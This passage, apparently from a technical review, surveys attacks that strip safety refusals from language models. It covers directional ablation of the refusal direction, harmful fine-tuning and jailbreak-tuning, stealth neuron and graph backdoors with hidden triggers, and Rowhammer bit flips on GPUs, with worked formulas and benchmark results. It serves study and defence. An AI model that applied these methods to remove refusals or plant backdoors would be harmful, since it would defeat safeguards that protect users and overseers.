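Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals and left 30–50% of the other kinds of refusal in place. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, in which removing the same direction stopped under 2% of Gemma's refusals.

### The wrong zero

Ablation sets the component along r to zero. That makes sense only if zero corresponds to not refusing, and Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it usually doesn't. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and answered requests can have a sizeable component along r too. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here marks where "no refusal" lies. Marshall and colleagues put it at the mean activation on answered requests, μ, and correct the projection accordingly:

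x ← x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ)

Continuing the example, suppose the activations for answered requests average μ = (1, 0.5), so r·μ = 1. The original x had a component of 2 along r. Plain ablation reduces it to 0, as far below the average for answered requests as x was above it. The corrected version reduces it only to 1, the average, and gives (1.4, 0.2).

Marshall and colleagues then added a chosen multiple of the refusal direction to the corrected activation, and tested this on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, the multiple determined whether the model refused, almost regardless of whether the request was harmful. Adding the vector without first removing the existing component controlled refusal much less consistently. The best settings lay somewhat beyond the two means, which fits Piras and colleagues' finding that an attack works better if it pushes activations past the boundary.

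The clearest evidence for the correction came from a model based on RWKV, a recurrent design that does not use ordinary attention. After plain ablation the model produced strings of digits and symbols, while the corrected version gave a coherent reply. Marshall and colleagues show this with only one example.

### A 320-billion-parameter model

Large open-weight models no longer share the design of the models that Arditi and colleagues worked with. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues tested the attack on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Most of its layers have 288 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses eight of them for each token. More than 12,000 matrices write to its residual stream, which consists of four parallel streams that the model mixes at every layer.

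Removing one direction still stopped most refusals. Across seven sets of harmful requests, refusal rates ranged from 51% to 100% before the edit and from 8% to 48% after it, with drops of 41 to 89 percentage points. Of the 799 requests that could be compared, the edit stopped 546 refusals and introduced two. Excluding the requests used to find the direction hardly changed the results. Four capability tests showed no detectable loss, although the margin of error on MMLU allows a drop of 3.7 points.

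As a control, Shi and colleagues ablated one random direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The model then refused 98.7% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 99.3% before. Ablating the refusal direction instead lowered the rate to 32.0%.

The researchers also measured how much each type of block contributed. They applied the ablation to every combination of three groups of weights, using 256 requests of which the original model refused 94.9%:

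| Weights affected | Fall in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 3.9 |
| Dense and shared feed-forward blocks | 1.6 |
| Experts | 14.8 |
| Attention and dense blocks | 6.6 |
| Dense blocks and experts | 29.5 |
| Attention and experts | 54.1 |
| All three | 77.6 |

The separate effects add up to only 20.3 points, so about three quarters of the full effect appears only when the attacker edits the groups together. A threshold could produce this pattern. For example, the model might refuse whenever the component along r exceeds 1, with attention contributing 1.5, the dense blocks 0.5 and the experts 2. Removing any one group would leave at least 2, so the model would still refuse, but removing both attention and the experts would leave 0.5, which is below the threshold. Shi and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they warn that their figures do not show where the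 model represents refusal. The figures do show that the attacker needs a complete list of writing matrices, because an edit that reached attention and the dense blocks but missed the experts would change very little, even though it would appear to have worked.

The four streams made no difference, because the model mixes them by multiplying each whole vector by a number and adding the results. If none of the four vectors has a component along r, the mixed vectors have none either.

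The edited model still refused some requests, and its refusal rate varied by subject. On StrongREJECT, it refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 15% about illegal goods. Each category had fewer than 30 requests, so these percentages are rough.

Shi and colleagues tried to remove the remaining refusals by computing new sets of directions from the resistant categories alone. With one to 12 directions, between 20% and 47% of those refusals remained. This should give defenders little reassurance, because the refusals that disappeared include some of the most important ones. On HarmBench, the edited model refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and about 16% of 19 requests about chemical and biological harm.

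### Older and newer releases

The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, a newer editing method, has suggested that removing a direction works increasingly badly on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using 972 harmful requests and the same limited search for good settings each time. The table shows how often each model still refused. The refined version of ablation leaves out the part of the direction that harmless activations share and preserves the size of each row of the weights. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation uses optimisation instead of a direction to make each matrix process harmful requests more like harmless ones.

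| Older → newer model | Unedited (%) | Plain ablation (%) | Refined ablation (%) | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
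| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Newer models were not consistently more resistant than older ones. Only the OLMo pair showed an increase in resistance to direction-based methods that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated searches. A model that resists one ablation method may still be vulnerable to another. Plain ablation had no useful effect on Gemma 4, but Arbitrary-Rank Ablation removed nearly all its refusals.

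Part of the resistance comes from the models' architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each block's output before adding it to the stream, multiplying each coordinate by its own factor. If those factors were 1 and 2, the ablated vector (0.8, −0.6) would become (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r instead of 0. Correcting the refined version for this rescaling reduced refusal by 3 to 20 points in all four models, but it also lowered Gemma 4's average capability by about 21 points. Developers can also make a model resist the attack deliberately. For example, *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests no longer separate along the refusal direction.

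Young's figures reflect a fixed amount of effort. For comparison, Young downloaded eight models that other people had edited, and four of them refused less often than Young's best version of the same model. One edited copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version, and its average capability score was within a point of the original model's.

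## Fine-tuning that undoes safety training

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. The attacker supplies requests paired with the answers they want, and an ordinary training algorithm determines which weights to change. Unlike directional ablation, fine-tuning doesn't depend on a theory of how the model represents refusal.

### A gradient step on example answers

The procedure is the same one that developers use to teach refusal. The training program runs a request and its example answer through the model. At each position in the answer, it checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss adds up the model's surprise:

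L = −Σₜ ln p(answer token t | request, earlier answer tokens)

The loss is zero if the model was certain of every token, and it grows as the model finds tokens less likely. The program then moves every weight w a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

For the logits, the derivative has a simple form. At each position it is the probability the model gave to token k, minus 1 if k is the token in the example:

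∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

The term yₖ is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. The earlier model has two possible first tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Here" with a logit of 0. It gives "Here" a probability of 12%, so if the example answer begins with "Here", the derivatives are 0.88 for "Sorry" and −0.88 for "Here". If the step acted directly on the logits with η = 1, they would become 1.12 and 0.88, and the probability of "Here" would rise to 44%. A second step would raise it to 71%. Real training changes the logits indirectly, by adjusting the weights, and they usually change more slowly.

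The same formula may explain why the model keeps most of its knowledge. Once an answer has begun with "Here", a model that learned the subject in pretraining may already give many of the remaining tokens a high probability. A token with a probability of 95% produces a derivative of only −0.05, so the largest corrections tend to occur where the model would have refused. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens. By contrast, dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have repeatedly been enough to undo safety training.

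This is only a tendency, because every training step changes weights that the model also uses for other things. Careless settings can damage those other abilities, as with the Qwen3-8B model that fell to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

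W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8. W holds 16,777,216 numbers. B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the attacker can add it to W after training without making the model larger.

At rank 8, BA can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions. The ablation in the previous section needs only one. It replaces W with W − r(rᵀW), which LoRA can produce at rank 1 with B = −r and A = rᵀW, though training won't necessarily find that edit.

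In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-workers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's hosted service, for less than $0.20, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts. That year, Simon Lermen and co-workers used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

### What the examples contain

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Someone who holds the weights can train it on these examples alone, for as long as they like.

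Benign fine-tuning uses harmless examples, and any weakening of refusal is accidental. A developer who trains a model on legal documents, for example, gives it no examples of refusal, so the training loss doesn't penalise changes that happen to weaken refusal.

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a prompt attack. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) added a jailbreak or other fixed wording to each harmful training request, then used the same wording when prompting the trained model. Some wordings set the model's helpfulness against its safety training ("competing objectives"). Others were arbitrary triggers (backdoors) or harmless style instructions. The competing-objectives wordings were generally the most effective.

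Adding a jailbreak to the prompt of a model trained only on plain harmful examples gave only part of the effect, so the full effect requires using the jailbreak in training too. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training, although Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a post from the research group FAR.AI, tentatively suggests that the method works by attacking one weak point repeatedly instead of spreading the training out. The two-token example roughly illustrates this. If the added wording alone cuts the gap between the logits from 2 to 1, "Here" starts at 27% instead of 12%, and one step raises it to 61% instead of 44%.

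The advantage of jailbreak-tuning depends on how scarce the harmful examples are. Murphy and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on mixtures that were at most 2% harmful. With very little or very intense training, all the attacks gave similar results. Between those extremes, the competing-objectives version did clearly better, and as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusal almost entirely. A customer of a hosted service may have to keep the harmful share low to get past the provider's checks. An attacker with the weights faces no such checks and should therefore gain less from jailbreak-tuning.

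### TamperBench

Earlier studies used different models, requests and training settings, so it was hard to tell which attack was strongest or which model was hardest to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to standardize these comparisons. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were base models, some had been further trained as assistants, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

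Each model underwent nine attacks. Four were benign or harmful fine-tuning, each with and without LoRA. The others were an attack that used harmful examples in French, three forms of jailbreak-tuning, and an embedding attack.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of training settings, then kept the most harmful result within their one-tenth limit on capability loss. The search took 6,720 training runs in total. They tested the embedding attack with only one fixed setting because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so its ranking is less certain.

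At least one attack raised each of the 21 models' StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. A model that refused nothing and earned 4 out of 5 on both ratings would score 0.75. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
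| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style instructions | 0.76 |

In TamperBench, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average lead over plain harmful fine-tuning was only 0.02. The small lead fits the pattern in Murphy and colleagues' mixtures, because TamperBench trained its harmful attacks on harmful examples alone. LoRA was almost as effective as training every weight. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

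Benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, but by much less. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two benign attacks averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones. The 0.35 average probably overstates the harmfulness that benign fine-tuning usually causes by accident, because the search picked the most harmful of 40 settings for the benign attacks as well. A developer with a harmless purpose would choose settings for some other reason.

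The malicious scores may also be slightly high, because the search maximised the same score that the benchmark reports. The choice of judge matters more. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the replies with a smaller judge model, the malicious average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.85 to 0.76. The main patterns across models mostly stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

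After the malicious fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model both refused 10% of requests on average, as measured by the StrongREJECT components. In this model, at least, the earlier assistant training left no measurable extra resistance. The assistant version gave slightly better answers because it was better at following instructions.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. The assistant version of the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the base version 0.84, partly because the assistant version still refused more often and partly because its answers were worse. Very small models can also look resistant because their answers are less useful. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate.

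More training data helped the attacker only modestly. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best LoRA attacks scored about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.70 with 3,000.

Two larger models were no more resistant in a smaller check with 30 trials per attack. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which the researchers ran only on the Qwen model, reached 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the smaller Qwen model. Two models and two attacks are too few to establish a trend, but the results are evidence against the weakness being limited to small models.

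Defences have mostly failed to prevent fine-tuning from undoing safety training. An attacker can also keep training a defended model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Few Steps Further*, and all 72 runs left the model more harmful than it started.

### Willingness and ability

None of these scores shows that fine-tuning taught a model anything dangerous. On a test of hazardous knowledge that counts a refusal as a wrong answer, a model's score is roughly:

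score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers

Suppose a released model refuses 95% of the questions on a test and gets 40% of the others right, so it scores 2%. An attack that removes every refusal would raise the score to 40% without teaching the model anything. Only a rise above 40% would be evidence of new ability. Unlearning makes it harder to tell new ability from recovered knowledge, since knowledge that looks absent may return quickly. Che and colleagues reversed several unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

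Restoring a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests takes little time. Murphy and colleagues' training runs on open-weight models took 15 minutes on average on high-end processors. Teaching a model a skill it lacks also requires examples of that skill, which someone has to collect or create. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they consider it an open question how much of an obstacle the data would be.

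### Developers' worst-case tests

A developer can try this attack on a model before releasing its weights. Among the strategies the UK AI Security Institute considers particularly useful for open-weight systems are full-access audits that include testing a model's capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They tested the willingness and ability of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, separately.

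Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To increase the model's ability, the researchers trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, but much of the rise came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused everything, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusal was not the main obstacle, the retrained model scored below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

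Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with browsing.

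The cybersecurity result separates the two effects more cleanly, because gpt-oss had never refused those tests. Training had no refusals to remove, and it produced only a slight gain on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model that Wallace and colleagues tested scored 0% without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which narrow training in hacking would not be expected to fix.

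These tests give a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list some ways a better-equipped attacker might do more: larger and more varied training sets, more elaborate software around the model, and further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss also relied on a comparison with open-weight models that were already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to the open-weight frontier without advancing it substantially. The comparison was fairly cautious, because they did not retrain the rival models and so underestimated them. But they acknowledge that this reasoning could let a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, reach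 a dangerous level. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own framework without external oversight.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published pre-release tests of this kind. In July 2026, the company Thinking Machines released another, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, along with a smaller version. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which it used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, versions of both models that it had fine-tuned to comply gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models gave.

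That is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines gives no scores for these variants and describes training them to comply, not to get better at anything dangerous. The test therefore covers the cheap attack but doesn't show what dangerous capabilities a well-funded one could add.

Cheap fine-tuning attacks matter more as the underlying models improve. Thinking Machines points to Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. If an open-weight model had that ability, an attacker would only need to remove its refusals to use it.

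## Small edits and bit flips in a model other people use

An attacker with write access to a model that other people use wants to avoid suspicion, unlike someone who fine-tunes their own copy. The model must therefore behave normally almost all the time, which favours small, narrow edits. The attacker can alter the model's files before delivery or corrupt the memory of the machine that runs it.

### A neuron that responds to one prompt

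Each row of a feed-forward block's first matrix and the matching column of its second form a neuron. In simplified form, a neuron with row w, threshold b and column u adds this to the residual stream:

max(0, w·x − b) u

Here x is the block's rescaled input, which has a roughly constant length. If w·x is below b, the neuron adds nothing. An attacker can overwrite one neuron so that w points in the same direction as x for a chosen trigger prompt, and b is just below the resulting value of w·x. On that prompt, the column u then pushes the model towards the attacker's reply.

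Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers with length 1, and the trigger's activation is (0.6, 0.8). With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0.98, the trigger gives w·x = 1, which is above b, so the neuron fires. A nearby activation of (0.8, 0.6) gives only 0.96, so the neuron doesn't fire. About 6% of all directions in the plane would make it fire. That share shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, although real activations vary in far fewer.

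Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, proved a limit on how often other prompts can set off such a neuron. Their bound amounts to:

P(a random prompt activates the neuron) ≤ √q

The quantity q is the chance that, for two prompts drawn at random, the first prompt's activation reaches about as far along the direction of the second prompt's activation as the second activation does itself. If q is one in a million, at most one prompt in a thousand activates the neuron.

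The experiments went much better for the editor than this worst case. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 edits, one at a time, from each of two sets of factual prompts. They used Llama 3 8B, the older GPT-J, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the sets activated the edited neuron. Each edit required only a few runs of the model, often feasible on a laptop, and no access to the training data. They also propose using the method for legitimate repairs, such as correcting one wrong answer without changing the others.

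Ordinary tests miss such an edit because they only sample the model's behaviour. If one prompt in ten million sets off the trigger, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker can make the trigger even harder to find by misspelling it or putting an unrelated sentence before it.

A rare trigger also limits the attacker, who has to get it to the model, for example by typing it into a public service or planting it in a document that the model will read. Using a common question as the trigger would affect more people, but testers would be more likely to try it. Sutton and colleagues worry most about models that run code or write to databases, where one bad reply could delete data and look like an ordinary mistake.

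### A changed graph with unchanged weights

Some model files also contain a computational graph, which lists the operations the software performs, in order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the graph without changing the weights. The added operations check the prompt for a secret phrase and, if they find it, apply a form of directional ablation. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% in Llama 3.2 3B.

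The altered models took about 1.2% longer to run. Schulz and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, report that ordinary replies looked the same as before, but they give no benchmark scores. The claim is still plausible, because without the phrase the graph passes the original values through. The researchers also cite earlier demonstrations that used the same approach for other purposes, including one in which a phrase made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed output and another in which a trigger stopped an image network from recognising a particular person.

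### Edits on instruction

Both methods require someone who understands the model's internals. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026), Wang, Lu and Li tested whether a general-purpose language model could supply that expertise. They gave five models the weights of a small network and a plain-language description of the hidden behaviour they wanted. Each model could inspect and change the weights but could not run the network, compute gradients or see examples of the task.

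The attack targeted three networks: a classifier of handwritten digits with about 235,000 weights, the image classifier ResNet-18 with about 11 million, and the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with about 494 million. The researchers had fine-tuned the language model to sort news articles into four topics. The backdoor was meant to make each network choose a particular wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. The trigger was a white patch in one corner for images and one extra word at the end for news articles, which the language model was then supposed to label as sports.

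The table gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on ordinary inputs, both in percent. Before the edits, accuracy was 95.0% for the digit classifier, 92.0% for ResNet-18 and 94.8% for Qwen.

| Editing model | Digit classifier | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 / 95.0 | 100 / 90.5 | 100 / 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 95.0 | 100 / 83.5 | 0.9 / 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 / 95.0 | 100 / 85.8 | 0.9 / 80.7 |
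| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 / 95.0 | 100 / 69.5 | 3.5 / 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 / 95.0 | 1.3 / 91.6 | 1.0 / 94.8 |

GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit classifier and 119,300 in Qwen, or 0.02% of Qwen's weights. Smaller edits did not always do less damage to ordinary accuracy. Of the four successful ResNet-18 edits, the one by DeepSeek's model changed the fewest weights but reduced ordinary accuracy the most.

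The 100% figures measure how often the trigger worked in a finished network, not how often a request for a backdoor would succeed. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of repeated attempts, so they could not estimate that success rate or how often the editing models refused. The largest target was tiny by current standards and only had to choose among four labels. Making a large chat model take a harmful action would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues mention *Lazarus*, a Microsoft study from the same month that makes AI agents take harmful actions by reprogramming a few dormant neurons, but it uses a specialised editing procedure.

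Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples also gave Qwen a backdoor that worked every time. Editing on instruction therefore gives the attacker no new power over the model, but it takes less skill and no training data. The attacker still needs write access to the weights.

### The supply chain and what a signature covers

Before anyone uses an open-weight model, one group may train it, another fine-tune it, and a third compress it or convert it to another format, after which a website distributes it and a company installs it. Anyone who can replace the files at one of these steps can insert a hidden edit. Sutton and colleagues list redistributors, disgruntled employees and malware as possible sources of such edits. Users of a closed model have to trust fewer parties, but they still depend on the developer's staff and the host's security.

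Hashing can detect many of these changes. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the file does. The publisher can sign the hash with a private key, which lets users check that their copy matches the published one. This check detects a change to six weights as reliably as a full retraining.

An integrity check has to cover everything that affects the computation. A hash of the weights alone would miss a backdoor in the graph. Schulz and colleagues note that ONNX, the file format they used, has no built-in integrity check. They recommend signing the whole graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and comparing deployed graphs with stored copies. A hash of the complete file would also work if the user had a trusted hash to compare it with.

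A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it. If an insider edits the model before signing, the altered version gets a valid signature. Hashing is also little use for checking derived copies, because every conversion or fine-tune produces a new file with a new hash. Comparing behaviour before and after a conversion is not a reliable substitute, because conversion can change behaviour without any attack. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of a standard ONNX optimiser in which nearly 30% of image-classification and similar networks changed in accuracy. Whoever makes a derived copy therefore needs to sign it, and users have to trust that person too.

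### One bit in the exponent

Even a correctly signed file gives no protection once the model is in memory. Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the number is:

weight = ±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 15)

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of about −0.109, which is −1.75 × 2^−4. Its exponent field holds 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping one bit of the fraction might change the weight to −1.875 × 2^−4, or about −0.117. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes the field to 11011, or 27, and the weight to −1.75 × 2^12, or −7,168, which is 65,536 times as large. If the input to that weight is 0.5, its contribution to the next sum changes from about −0.05 to −3,584 and may outweigh everything else in that sum.

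Rowhammer lets an attacker cause such a flip without permission to write to the weight. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers had studied this in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The team found eight bits they could flip on an Nvidia RTX A6000. One flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and all five classifiers they tested fell below 1%.

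Destroying a model takes little precision, but its operator would soon notice the damage. Coalson and colleagues instead searched for combinations of bit flips that would stop a language model from refusing requests but otherwise leave it working normally. They studied ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Assuming an attacker could flip any bit, 5 to 25 flips were enough. On 159 harmful requests, success rates ranged from 80% to 98%, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by only 2.3 points.

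About 64% of the chosen flips were in the second exponent bit and 32% in the first. Flipping the second bit multiplies or divides a weight by 256, compared with 65,536 for the first, and this smaller change can be enough to alter the model's behaviour without ruining its text. Larger models were no safer. The Vicuna models, whose only safety training was supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 flips, compared with 13 to 25 for models with further training.

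The refusal direction remained active in the altered models. In a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, activations on harmful requests aligned with it almost as closely as before the attack, whereas directional ablation removes the activations' component along that direction. A monitor that only checked whether the refusal direction was missing would not detect these bit flips.

Limiting each weight to its original range is a more direct defence. In three models, it lowered the attack's average success rate from 87% to 10%. When Coalson and colleagues searched again for flips that stayed within the limits, the rate rose to 70%. Reloading the model from a clean file removes the flips, but the operator first has to suspect a problem.

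### What the hardware has to allow

Coalson and colleagues also carried out the attack on a real A6000. They found ten bit positions in its memory that they could flip, and they needed only two of them, which they reused for different weights. Across five language models, success rates ranged from 69% to 91%. Several conditions had to hold:

- **Shared hardware.** The attacker has to run their own program on the GPU that holds the victim's model. Coalson and colleagues assumed a cloud service on which customers take turns on one GPU, with particular memory-management software. Someone who can only send prompts cannot do this.
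- **Vulnerable memory.** The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an RTX 3080, or on an A100, a server card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia uses GDDR memory in both consumer and server cards but HBM only in server cards, according to the *GPUHammer* paper. The largest models usually run on HBM cards, so they have been less exposed to this attack.
- **Knowledge of the weights.** The attacker has to know which bits matter, which is easiest if the victim runs an open-weight model.
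- **Weak error correction.** In these experiments, the card's error correction was off. It can repair any single flipped bit, but Lin and colleagues found that it slows some work by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory.

The attacker doesn't always need the exact weights. Coalson and colleagues found bit flips in one version of the Tulu 3 model that worked on 70% of requests in a version with more safety training. Flips from a Vicuna model worked on 49% of requests in the Llama 2 chat model, which shares its pretraining. Success fell below 20% between models with different pretraining or sizes.

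Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, assume even less. Their attacker knows only the victim's architecture, looks for sensitive weights in a public model of the same design, and aims to degrade the victim's output or force a chosen answer. They report that the sensitive positions stay the same after fine-tuning. Both results can be true, because damaging a model may depend on broad features that related models share, while removing only its refusals requires a closer match.

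### From flipped weights to control of the machine

When the Toronto researchers reported GPUHammer to Nvidia in January 2025, the company confirmed the problem and recommended turning on error correction. It repeated the advice in a public notice in July, as TechRepublic reported in *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The advice was sound for the attacks known then, because they produced only single-bit errors. Two later papers from the same group describe stronger attacks.

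Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, also worked on an A6000 with error correction off, which they found was the default at two cloud providers. They flipped bits in the page tables instead of the weights. Page tables are the records that determine which parts of memory a program can reach. The flips gave an ordinary program read and write access to all the GPU's memory. They then took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU (a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach) turned on.

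A model is much easier to attack for someone who controls the memory. The researchers read a language model's weights out of the GPU, so an attacker could learn them during the attack. They also changed one instruction in an Nvidia software library, which cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without altering a weight. Checking the weights in memory would not reveal that change. In principle, someone with this access could rewrite whole matrices rather than being limited to 25 bit flips. Nvidia responded that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

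Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then attacked the error correction. They tested the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards. With correction off, they produced about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes, the unit that the correction is thought to protect. The correction detects two flips but cannot repair them. Three flips can look the same as one, in which case the correction changes the wrong bit and reports no serious problem.

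On the A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. About 10 milliseconds after each error, every program on the card stops until someone resets the card. That delay was long enough to take over the host computer if the IOMMU was off. The researchers also found one silent triple-bit error, which allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

The A6000 is the only card on which the paper demonstrates a takeover with error correction on, because the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reported such a takeover on all four cards. The article also raised the possibility that the A100 is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100's error correction would also fail against triple-bit errors,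 but they produced no flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested.

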